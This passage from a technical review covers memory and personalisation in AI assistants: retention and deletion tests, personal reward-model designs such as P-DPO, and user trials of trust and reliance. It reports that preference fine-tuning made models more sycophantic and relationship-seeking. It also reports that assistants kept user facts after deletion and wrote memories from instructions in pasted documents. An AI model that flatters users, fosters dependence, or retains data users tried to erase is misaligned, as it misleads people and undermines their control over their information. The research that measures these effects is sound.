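Pasted text is another source of error. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave assistants personal documents containing words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or rewrite. Microsoft's Copilot retained 65.1% of the personal facts when they appeared in these documents, compared with 39.8% when they came up in ordinary conversation. For Claude, the figures were 47.0% and 31.3%. A developer can reduce this risk by having the assistant follow instructions to save information only when they appear in the user's own message, not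 in quoted or attached text.

### Inference without a record

A model can also adapt to a user it has no stored facts about. Someone who writes "my Year 9s bombed their mocks" is probably a teacher in England or Wales. The model has learned from its training text which expressions tend to occur together, so the phrase makes it more likely to reply in ways that suit a British teacher. Spelling, slang, technical vocabulary and mistakes in a second language can have similar effects. The guess may be wrong (the writer could be a private tutor), and the user has no stored entry to correct.

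Dash and colleagues showed how easily openly available models can turn messages into a profile. Given as few as ten examples, the models wrote the notes that ChatGPT might have saved. Two of the researchers rated about four-fifths of these notes as highly similar to ChatGPT's own. When the models processed all the messages, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the share of notes containing sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The notes mostly restated what people had written, so the experiment does not measure how well a model infers traits that users did not mention.

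Turning memory off does not prevent this kind of inference. A tester can look for it by asking the same question in different spellings, dialects and levels of fluency, and checking whether the answers differ in ways they should not.

### What the controls leave in place

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users see what their assistants have remembered, but the view may be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary leaves out some details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested how much was missing. They invented two people with about 83 personal facts each and worked these facts into conversations on free accounts, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory. ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the facts, and questions about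 individual facts revealed a further 31 percentage points. Gemini showed none on a memory page but revealed 30% when asked. Claude had no gap between what its page showed and what questions revealed. The exact figures may not hold for current products, because the test used only two invented people and OpenAI was replacing its memory system during those months. Users still have reason to ask about specific facts as well as check the page.

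Editing a note about a user doesn't necessarily change the source it came from. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring up a fact, but the original chat, file or email remains. If the woman wants ChatGPT to forget her son's diet entirely, she has to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she mentioned it, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. In Claude, she would have to delete both the memory and the conversation, because deleting one leaves the other, and a search can still find the conversation. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect any app that contains the information. OpenAI deletes synced bank account data within 30 days of disconnection, but the figures in old chats and any financial memories stay until the user removes them.

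Even complete deletion may not work immediately. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual facts to make lucky guesses unlikely, deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct fact in 26.7% of its answers and Copilot in 23.8%, against 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. A user therefore can't rely on a deletion made the day before. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so the test does not show that the company keeps the facts permanently.

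Unsaved chats keep new information out of memory, but each product has exceptions. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, as TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports, and an employer with a Team or Enterprise account can export them. Gemini keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours, according to Android Authority. Turning off memory for a single Claude chat gives less protection than incognito mode, because the chat stays in the user's history and later searches can find it.

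Warning users before they disclose something sensitive could prevent the system from recording it. If users have opted in, Claude tells them when it saves something sensitive, but by then they have already sent the message. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message before the user sends it, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it might replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting.

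They tested the rewritten wording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites to be more private than the originals, and human annotators found that around nine in ten still produced a useful answer. The test did not check whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from the new wording. A question about quitting cannabis can also still suggest that the user takes it, if the account has their name on it. Some questions need the personal details. One participant listed her weight, symptoms and a high blood-sugar result to ask whether she might have diabetes, and without those facts she could get only general information.

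## Tailoring replies through prompts and through training

Developers can use information about a user to tailor an assistant's replies in two ways. The first is a form of prompting, in which the software adds the information to the model's context as text, such as a note that the user likes bullet points. The second is preference fine-tuning, in which the developer changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers it computes with, so that it favours the kind of reply the user tends to choose. For example, the developer could train the model on fifty occasions when she picked a bulleted reply over a paragraph.

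Prompting takes effect with the next message, and the user can read and correct the prompt. It also works on models that a developer can access only through another company's interface. However, the model has to process the prompt again for every reply, and users can write down only the preferences they are aware of. Training can pick up preferences that nobody has described, but it needs recorded choices and stores the result as numbers that nobody can read.

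### Past choices in a prompt

A list of replies that a user chose or rejected is harder for a model to use than a direct instruction such as "keep it short", because the model has to work out the user's reasons. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had a language model guess why a user had preferred one reply to another. They kept the explanations that helped predict the same user's other choices and had the model condense them into a short description of the person, then added a few of the most informative past choices as examples.

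They tested this on real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and of PRISM, an international collection of ratings. The task was to predict which of two replies a user had preferred, on pairs chosen because automated judges disagreed about them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without information about the user, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 54% on PRISM. With the new prompts, it reached 62% and 57%. For Chatbot Arena users, five past choices were enough to make predictions more accurate than having no information about the user. Age, occupation and other demographic details did not improve this model's predictions on PRISM.

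A reward model given no information about the individual did better still. After training on thousands of comparisons from each site, it predicted 71% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM. Adding the personal descriptions raised these figures by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. A developer who compares personalised prompts only with an untrained model may therefore credit personalisation with a gain when ordinary training on other people's choices would have produced a larger one.

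Models can also use past choices without learning what the user preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models to read a user's earlier pairs of replies, labelled as chosen or rejected, and predict the next choice. They then swapped the labels, so that the same text described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models were still using the text. In one case, including the earlier pairs raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new choices was only 53%. The models had probably relied on shortcuts, such as recognising questions the user had asked before.

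Wang and colleagues then tried a method between prompting and ordinary training. For each past pair, the system makes a small temporary change to some of the model's parameters, so that replies resembling the chosen one score higher and those resembling the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels now changed 78% of the correct predictions, and accuracy on the same test rose from 53% to 75%. The users were simulated, and the models had roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may use the labels better. The swap is still an easy test for any system meant to learn from choices. If reversing a user's history barely changes the predictions, the system has not learned what that user likes.

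### Why one reward fails opposed users

Most preference training starts from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind the earlier example of users split 60/40 over direct answers. In this model, the probability that someone who asks question x prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Suppose Ana chooses a detailed reply over a concise one nine times out of ten, and Ben does the reverse. A reward model trained only on Ana's choices would score the detailed reply higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. One trained only on Ben's would score it lower by the same amount. If the developer pools equal numbers of choices from both, the detailed reply wins half the time, and the model gives the two replies the same score. It therefore predicts that Ana and Ben are each indifferent, although both have strong preferences.

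With four users like Ana for every one like Ben, the detailed reply wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The pooled estimate is now 16 percentage points too low for Ana and 64 too high for Ben. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that when a larger and a smaller group differ, the pooled estimate is always further from the smaller group's preference, and that gap grows as the majority does. They accept that pooling may be reasonable where people largely agree, for instance on factual accuracy and safety.

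The remedy is to let the reward depend on the user, u:

P(A preferred to B | x, u) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)).

The same reply can now score highly for Ana and poorly for Ben. The difficulty is learning r for someone who has made only a few choices, and the main designs differ in how much they rely on data from other users.

### Three designs for a personal reward

In the simplest design, the developer trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone, so the majority's preferences cannot override Ben's. But each model has to learn from scratch what almost everyone likes, which takes a lot of data.

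Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trains one reward model for everyone and adds a hidden variable, z. This is a short list of numbers that represents whatever makes a user's choices differ from other people's. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each question and reply into an embedding.
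2. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons, including which reply won, and estimates a range of likely values for z.
3. The system draws a value of z from that range, and the reward model uses it to score new replies.
4. During training, the system adjusts the encoder and the reward model together so that the scores predict the user's other choices.

In symbols, training maximises

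E[log P(A preferred to B | x, z)] − c · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

Here A is the reply the user chose, D is the set of comparisons given to the encoder, and q is the encoder's estimate of z. The KL term measures how far q lies from p, a standard distribution that is the same for everyone, and c sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. Because q is a range of values, it also shows how uncertain the system is about a user, and the system can choose its next question to reduce that uncertainty. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed.

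In one of the language tests, two simulated users agreed on their favourite and least favourite pets but disagreed about the two in between. On the disputed comparisons, a pooled reward model was right 63% of the time and the new method 100%. In a harder test, one type of user wanted helpful replies and another wanted honest ones. The pooled model scored 50% and the new method 75%.

The hidden variable z can stop distinguishing between users without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training sometimes gives every user practically the same z. The reward model can predict many choices from the text of the replies alone, and the penalty is smallest when z carries no information, so the model may learn not to use z. With four types of simulated user, this happened at every penalty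 weight they tried, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a pooled model.

Their remedy is to create an artificial opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected replies, then train the encoder to give the user and the opposite mirror-image values. This raised accuracy to about 62%. When Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on smaller models with four user types, it scored 59%, less than one point above a pooled model, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training set-up.

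A third design treats each person's reward as a weighted mix of shared factors, as in the earlier example of a user who valued technical detail above warmth, but the developer does not name the factors in advance. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned them from a table of users' choices between pairs of replies, by looking for a small number of factors that reproduced the pattern of choices. On one dataset, the factors included formality and length.

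Once the factors exist, the system needs to learn only a few weights for each new user. It shows the user a pair of replies for which the answers so far don't clearly predict a preference, updates the weights after the user chooses, and repeats this 10 to 20 times. The system can then favour replies with a high personal reward without retraining the model, for example by generating several candidates and sending the one with the highest reward. In simulations, it performed as well after 15 answers about pairs chosen this way as it did after more than 40 answers about random pairs. Separate models for each user needed about 25 times as much data as the shared factors to perform equally well.

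Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers. They learned each person's weights from 15 choices, then showed them 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default reply and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The result is encouraging because the researchers had learned the factors from simulated users. But the volunteers did not see replies tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

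Learning the factors requires many people to judge the same pairs. Few public datasets have this overlap, and the researchers had to fill the gaps in PRISM with simulated judgements.

### Personalised direct preference optimisation

All three designs produce a reward, which the developer then has to use to steer a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's probability during training as the reward. If π₀ is the model before training and π the model being trained, the implied reward is

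r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

plus a term that is the same for every reply and so cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the user prefers the chosen reply. Training would continue to push the two apart.

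Li and colleagues' P-DPO extends this method to individual users. Each user gets an embedding, which the software places in front of the question as if it were a few extra words. In one version, the embedding combines a part shared by all users with a personal adjustment, and training updates both along with the language model's parameters. New users get a generic embedding until the developer has trained one for them.

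For a pair in which user u chose A over B, let

m(u) = β log(π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x)).

This is the lead that the model gives the chosen reply when it has u's embedding. P-DPO minimises the average over all recorded choices of

−[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))],

where u₀ is the generic user. In words, training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, both for the person who made the choice and for a user about whom nothing is known. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 1 the model learns only from the personal version, and new users get an untrained embedding. At 0 the personal embeddings have no effect on training, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO on pooled choices.

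### PRISM-X: four models, judged by the people who supplied the data

Researchers had mostly tested these designs on simulated users, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested P-DPO on real ones in *PRISM-X*. They trained models on the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot replies in 2023, giving about 46 ratings each. In September 2025, they brought back 530 of these participants, from 52 countries, to try the models.

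Every participant compared four models. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was trained with P-DPO and used the participant's own embedding. The fourth was a generic Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers randomly assigned the fourth model's size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the type of description. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, while others added a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

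Participants did not know which model was which, and the researchers shuffled the models' positions on the screen. In each of four rounds, participants sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked to the models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said what they would hypothetically pay for each. The rounds covered a topic of the participant's choice, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing, which had not been a topic in 2023.

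| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, including in conversations about wellbeing. But pooled training alone produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal embedding added 1.5 points out of 100, and its advantage in first choices was borderline statistically significant. After the full conversations, participants did not reliably rank the personalised model first more often than the pooled one.

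The gap may be small because the pooled model had trained on the same participants' ratings. People with similar tastes may ask similar questions, so a pooled model can adapt to them somewhat without being given their identities. Outdated data is a less likely explanation, because when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This also suggests that people's broad wishes for AI change more slowly than critics of detailed user models might fear, though it is little evidence about their other goals.

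The poor result for prompting needs more caution, because the models were small by 2026 standards and Kirk and colleagues had not optimised the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in leading commercial systems. The type of description also seems to have mattered, although they call the differences between the prompting conditions minimal. Models given only demographic details averaged 52 points, while those given a summary averaged 59, roughly the same as the generic model's score of about 59. The demographic prompts therefore account for most of the penalty. The personalised fine-tuned model scored 65. Prompts also take more computation to run, since the demographic details averaged 175 tokens and the version with the summary 581, while the personal embedding took up the space of ten.

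### Longer, warmer and more agreeable replies

Participants chose replies partly for their length. First replies averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted ones. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted models than the generic one. The pooled model also lost much of its advantage, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one.

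Fine-tuning also changed how the models responded to people. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting as a companion, claiming shared experiences and encouraging emotional connection. They also scored 0.46 points higher for specificity and were slightly less willing to take a position. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a participant rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

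These results combine the pooled and personalised models, so they do not show that tailoring to individuals causes flattery. Training on people's choices in short tests was enough to increase flattery.

Participants also rated how an AI might learn about them. Methods that rely on deliberate input, such as ratings and stated preferences, scored an average of 74 out of 100 for acceptability. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physiological responses scored 53. P-DPO uses ratings, so it belongs with the methods people find more acceptable, provided they know their ratings will train a profile.

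### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people when they held their own conversations, but reversed the top two when they judged transcripts of the real conversations. The comparison between those two models is the one that matters for deciding whether individual training is worthwhile.

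Their predictions for individuals were weak. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when judging the real transcripts and matched it 32% of the time in its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, but their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model in 69% of rounds, far more often than the simulation matched their favourite.

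The order in which models appeared strongly influenced the simulated users. In their own conversations, they ranked the first model they saw best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while real people's top rankings were split almost evenly. They also chose blander subjects, such as universal basic income and remote work, while people raised abortion and the war between Israel and Palestinians. They flattered the models much more than people did.

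That last difference changed how the conversations developed. With real people, sycophancy on either side predicted slightly more of it from the other side in the next turn. With simulated users, a more flattering message tended to precede a less sycophantic reply. A developer who tests for flattery only with simulated users of this kind could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up with real ones. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, and newer methods may do better. Even so, the findings suggest treating the high accuracy figures from tests on invented users alone as evidence that a method can work, rather than as a forecast of how much real users will gain.

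### When users differ enough for tailoring to pay

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate model for each user, variational preference learning, putting a user's past choices in the prompt, and a reward model with user embeddings based on a design by Li and colleagues. With the most training data, the reward model with user embeddings performed best on all three datasets.

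| Dataset | Comparisons on which any users disagreed | Pooled model's accuracy | Accuracy with user embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes | 100% | 49% | 86% |
| Eight simulated users with partly shared tastes | 87% | 74% | 88% |
| Five people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 64% | 68% |

Tailoring gained 37 percentage points where users had opposite tastes, but only four among the real annotators. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to the "room for personalization", the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistently that person would repeat them. For the summaries, a majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time. The researchers estimate that people rarely agree with their own earlier judgements more than 90% of the time, so tailoring could add little.

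A developer can estimate this gap before building anything by asking a sample of users to judge the same pairs of replies, then repeating some of the pairs a week later. If users disagree with one another only slightly more than they disagree with their own earlier judgements, pooled training will be almost as good as personalised training.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some users. Among the eight simulated users, one had tastes so unusual that a majority vote matched only 33% of that user's choices. The pooled model predicted 35% of them, the user embeddings 57% and a separate model 71%. The embeddings were best on average, but they still pulled predictions for this user towards everyone else's choices. Developers should report accuracy for each user, or at least for those furthest from the majority.

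### The loss of general ability

Training on personal preferences can damage other things a model has learned. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning on the preference datasets, then retested it on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. They report losses of up to 20% and call this the "personalization tax".

Their detailed results suggest that the name is misleading. On the dataset with opposed tastes, separate models for each user fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning. The pooled model, which was not personalised, fell further, to 70% and 58%. It also lost more than the separate models on the other simulated dataset. On the Reddit summaries, the separate models lost nothing on either measure. The damage therefore seems to come largely from further training on narrow or contradictory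 preferences, and pooling people who contradict one another can make it worse.

The test also measures whether a reward model recognises the safer reply, not whether a chatbot writes dangerous ones. A language model trained on such a reward could still become more likely to write them. Any developer who fine-tunes on user choices, pooled or personal, should rerun the safety and reasoning tests afterwards and compare the results with the original model's.

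### Which method suits how much data

A developer usually has a few facts or requests that a new user has stated, but no record of the user's choices. Putting these facts and requests in the model's context is the only practical way to use them, and the best way to get it to follow an explicit instruction. Demographic details alone are a poor guide to someone's tastes, so a generic reply is a better default until the user has said or chosen something.

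Once a user has made about 5 to 20 choices, a developer can put those choices in a large model's prompt as examples or use them to set the weights in a mix of shared factors. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, after five choices, replies from variational preference learning were preferred to the original model's 78% of the time, and replies from the weighted mix 77% of the time. Variational preference learning stopped improving at 80%, while the mix reached 85% after 20 choices. The mix depends on having enough overlapping judgements from other people to learn the shared factors.

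Group preference optimisation, another of the eight methods, did well with 30 to 300 choices from a new user. It trains a small additional network on many users so that the network learns to adapt from a few examples. In the test by Dong and colleagues, it predicted 83% of new users' choices from 30 examples each, close to the 85% that separate models achieved with the full dataset. Continuing to train the pooled model on the new user's choices gave 71%, slightly worse than using it unchanged. These users were also simulated, and on the dataset with opposed tastes, group preference optimisation did no better than guessing.

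PRISM-X tested the case of thousands of users with a few dozen ratings each. A service in that position should start with pooled fine-tuning and add personal embeddings only if they beat the pooled model with the service's own users. Separate reward models become reasonable when each user supplies thousands of choices, or when a few users or groups want opposite things. With 1,000 training comparisons from the deliberately opposed users, separate models reached 74% and user embeddings only 55%. With 10,000 comparisons, the embeddings did better than the separate models.

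Training also makes it harder to undo what the system has learned. A developer can delete a note from the context or delete a user's embedding. But P-DPO trains the embedding and the shared parameters together, so the user's ratings also influence the model that everyone else uses. To remove that influence completely, the developer would have to retrain the model without those ratings.

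## Measuring whether personalisation helps users and earns their trust

Developers can most easily measure which reply people prefer, and most experiments on prompts and fine-tuning measured little else. But people can prefer an assistant that doesn't benefit them, so tests of personalisation need to measure other outcomes too.

### Liking, trust, reliance and benefit

Liking, stated trust, reliance and benefit are separate measures, and an increase in one need not bring an increase in the others. A student may enjoy talking to a personalised chemistry tutor (liking), say that she believes its explanations (stated trust) and drop her own answer whenever the tutor gives a different one (reliance), but do no better in an exam taken without it (no benefit). In PRISM-X, people preferred fine-tuned models that were also more flattering.

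Greater trust is an improvement only if people trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong, yet developers often treat any increase in trust as a benefit. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites two errors that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997: misuse, in which people rely on an automated system beyond its competence, and disuse, in which they reject a system that could have helped them. Greater trust reduces disuse but makes misuse worse.

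Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and a user decides whether to accept each answer. These invented figures compare a generic version with a personalised one.

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Personalised | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The user accepts 94 answers from the personalised version and only 70 from the generic one, and would probably report trusting it more. But the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers has shrunk from 50 percentage points to five, so the user can barely tell them apart. The user accepts 12 more correct answers and 12 more incorrect ones, which might be acceptable for recipes but not for doses of medicine.

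A tester needs questions with known answers to measure this gap. Many requests for personal advice have no known answer. For those requests, a tester can measure how much people rely on an assistant, but not whether they rely on it too much.

### Five days of relationship advice

In a Google DeepMind trial published in September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured liking, reliance and disclosure in the same people, but not whether participants' relationships improved. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about subjects such as boundaries, forgiveness and planning a difficult conversation. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day. A second group's chatbot drew on a memory of past sessions, and a third group's used the intake survey, which covered personality, politics, health, values and hobbies. On a seven-point scale, the memory group rated its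 chatbot 0.8 points more personalised than the control group did, and the survey group rated its chatbot 0.9 points more personalised.

The researchers preregistered some outcomes, naming them publicly before seeing the data, and corrected those results for the number of tests. The other results are exploratory and uncorrected, and with so many comparisons, a few could be significant by chance.

| Outcome | Change over five days, all groups | Personalised groups compared with control | Status |
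|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | No detectable difference | Preregistered |
| Competence and usefulness of the chatbot | Rose | No detectable difference | Exploratory |
| Reported depth of the conversation | Rose | No detectable difference | Preregistered |
| Personal disclosures counted in messages | Rose | Rose faster with memory | Exploratory |
| Willingness to act on the advice | Rose | Lower on day one in both groups | Exploratory |
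| Comfort with asking human experts, relative to the chatbot | | Higher in the survey group | Preregistered, with a changed analysis |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | No detectable difference | Preregistered |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Measured once | Slightly more with memory | Exploratory |
| Regret about sharing information | Measured once | No detectable difference | Preregistered |

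Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points between the first and last sessions. It averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The margins of error allow for a true difference of about 0.3 points. Personalisation therefore probably had less effect than the week of use, but the trial could have missed an effect half that size. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a four-week trial, also detected no effect of personalisation on how appealing people found the AI.

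Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise in all three groups to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial had no group that answered the daily questions without talking to a chatbot, and the topics changed from day to day. If they ran in the order listed, participants began by describing an ideal relationship and ended by preparing for a painful conversation. The last topic might feel more intimate with any listener.

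The first exception to the pattern was people's willingness to act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, it was 0.34 points lower on a seven-point scale in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but this cannot explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

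A difference in the instructions, which the researchers mention in a footnote, is a more likely explanation. Both personalised chatbots had a long set of rules on tailoring from the start, including one that very few replies should be generic. Their instructions, as printed, also include one to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control version lacks. These differences lasted all week, so the trial compared chatbots that differed in both prompt and personal data. The survey group's willingness rose faster than the control group's, closing about half the gap by the fifth day. A one-session test would have made personalisation look worse than it did by the end of the week.

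The second exception is disclosure, which was measured by having a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose fastest in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures against the control group's 3.04, although the difference in averages narrowly missed significance. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. Yet the memory group did not describe its conversations as any deeper than the other groups did. Developers who want to know whether memory leads people to disclose more should therefore count disclosures as well as ask users.

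The third concerns human advisers. After the week, participants in every group were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. The gap between the chatbot and experts was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group than in the control group. The gap between the chatbot and friends was also smaller, but that difference was not significant. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts stayed about the same. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person, but they did not test this. The outcome was preregistered, but they replaced the planned separate analyses with a combined one.

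On the last day, participants took a reliance test unrelated to relationships. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, earning ten cents for each valid use and another two dollars if all were valid. An AI panel showed ten plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten supposedly impossible ones, such as slicing bread. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions, but the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list.

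This is weak evidence about over-reliance on tailored advice, since everyone saw the same ready-made suggestions. Some of the "impossible" suggestions also work; for example, a straightened, magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. The task does test whether a week of personalised conversation makes people less careful with an AI on another subject, and the results showed no sign of this.

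### Tailored framing and warmth

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom that separated trust from reliance by recording what participants decided as well as what they felt. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build automatic flood barriers, where experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. They approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

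The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but Yazan and colleagues varied how it presented them in two ways. For half the participants, it explained the arguments through their work, studies or hobbies, a technique called contextualisation. Independently of this, half the participants had a warm assistant, which greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. The plain assistant had neither feature.

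The plain version lowered confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each reduced the shift by about seven points. The version with both persuaded about as well as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference between them was not significant. One possible reason is that references to someone's hobbies seem odd from an otherwise cold assistant. Another is that contextualised answers were about 21 words longer but gave no more information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and contextualisation were no longer significant, but their interaction was.

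Decisions followed a different pattern. Among participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% in each group rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed the rate of switching. These results show how much influence an ordinary assistant can have, but they are not a fair comparison of AI and experts, because the assistant spoke last, the experts could not reply, and the participants had nothing at stake.

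Neither feature changed how much participants said they trusted the assistant, either. People who rated the assistant more competent were more likely to follow it. But those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI rated it less competent and followed it more often, so a trust questionnaire alone would have misrepresented their behaviour. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overestimated their ability to judge the advice. The scenario had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether following the assistant was a mistake.

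Contextualising arguments with people's details and values clearly made them more likely to reconsider in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, because an analogy with someone's hobby gives them no new reason to change their mind, whereas an argument about their values may.

### A chatbot with personality sliders

Users can also tailor a chatbot themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could then change one after every turn.

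Their choices depended on the task. When discussing the nightmare, 63% repeatedly raised and lowered the settings in response to the chatbot, while in the team project 48% hardly changed them. They consistently wanted a helpful chatbot, but the other traits they favoured varied by task. This is a reason to let people change an assistant's manner during a conversation, since a single saved personality may suit only some of their tasks.

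The researchers also report a rise in trust from 3.57 to 3.85, but participants rated their trust in AI in general before the study and their trust in this particular chatbot afterwards. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their trust increased. The study also had no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, so three conversations with GPT-4.1, the model behind the chatbot, might have led to the same score without any sliders.

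A better test would ask everyone about the same chatbot and include two comparison groups. One would use a fixed default personality. The other would see the sliders follow earlier participants' settings but could not change them. Comparing the three groups would show whether people trust the chatbot because its manner suits them or because they enjoy controlling it. Testing whether they trust it more when it is right would also require questions with known answers.

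### Benefits in tutoring, health and customer service

A trial's ability to measure the effect of personalisation depends on what the comparison group received. If people with a tailored chatbot do better than people with no chatbot, the benefit may come from having a chatbot at all, and the tailoring may have contributed nothing.

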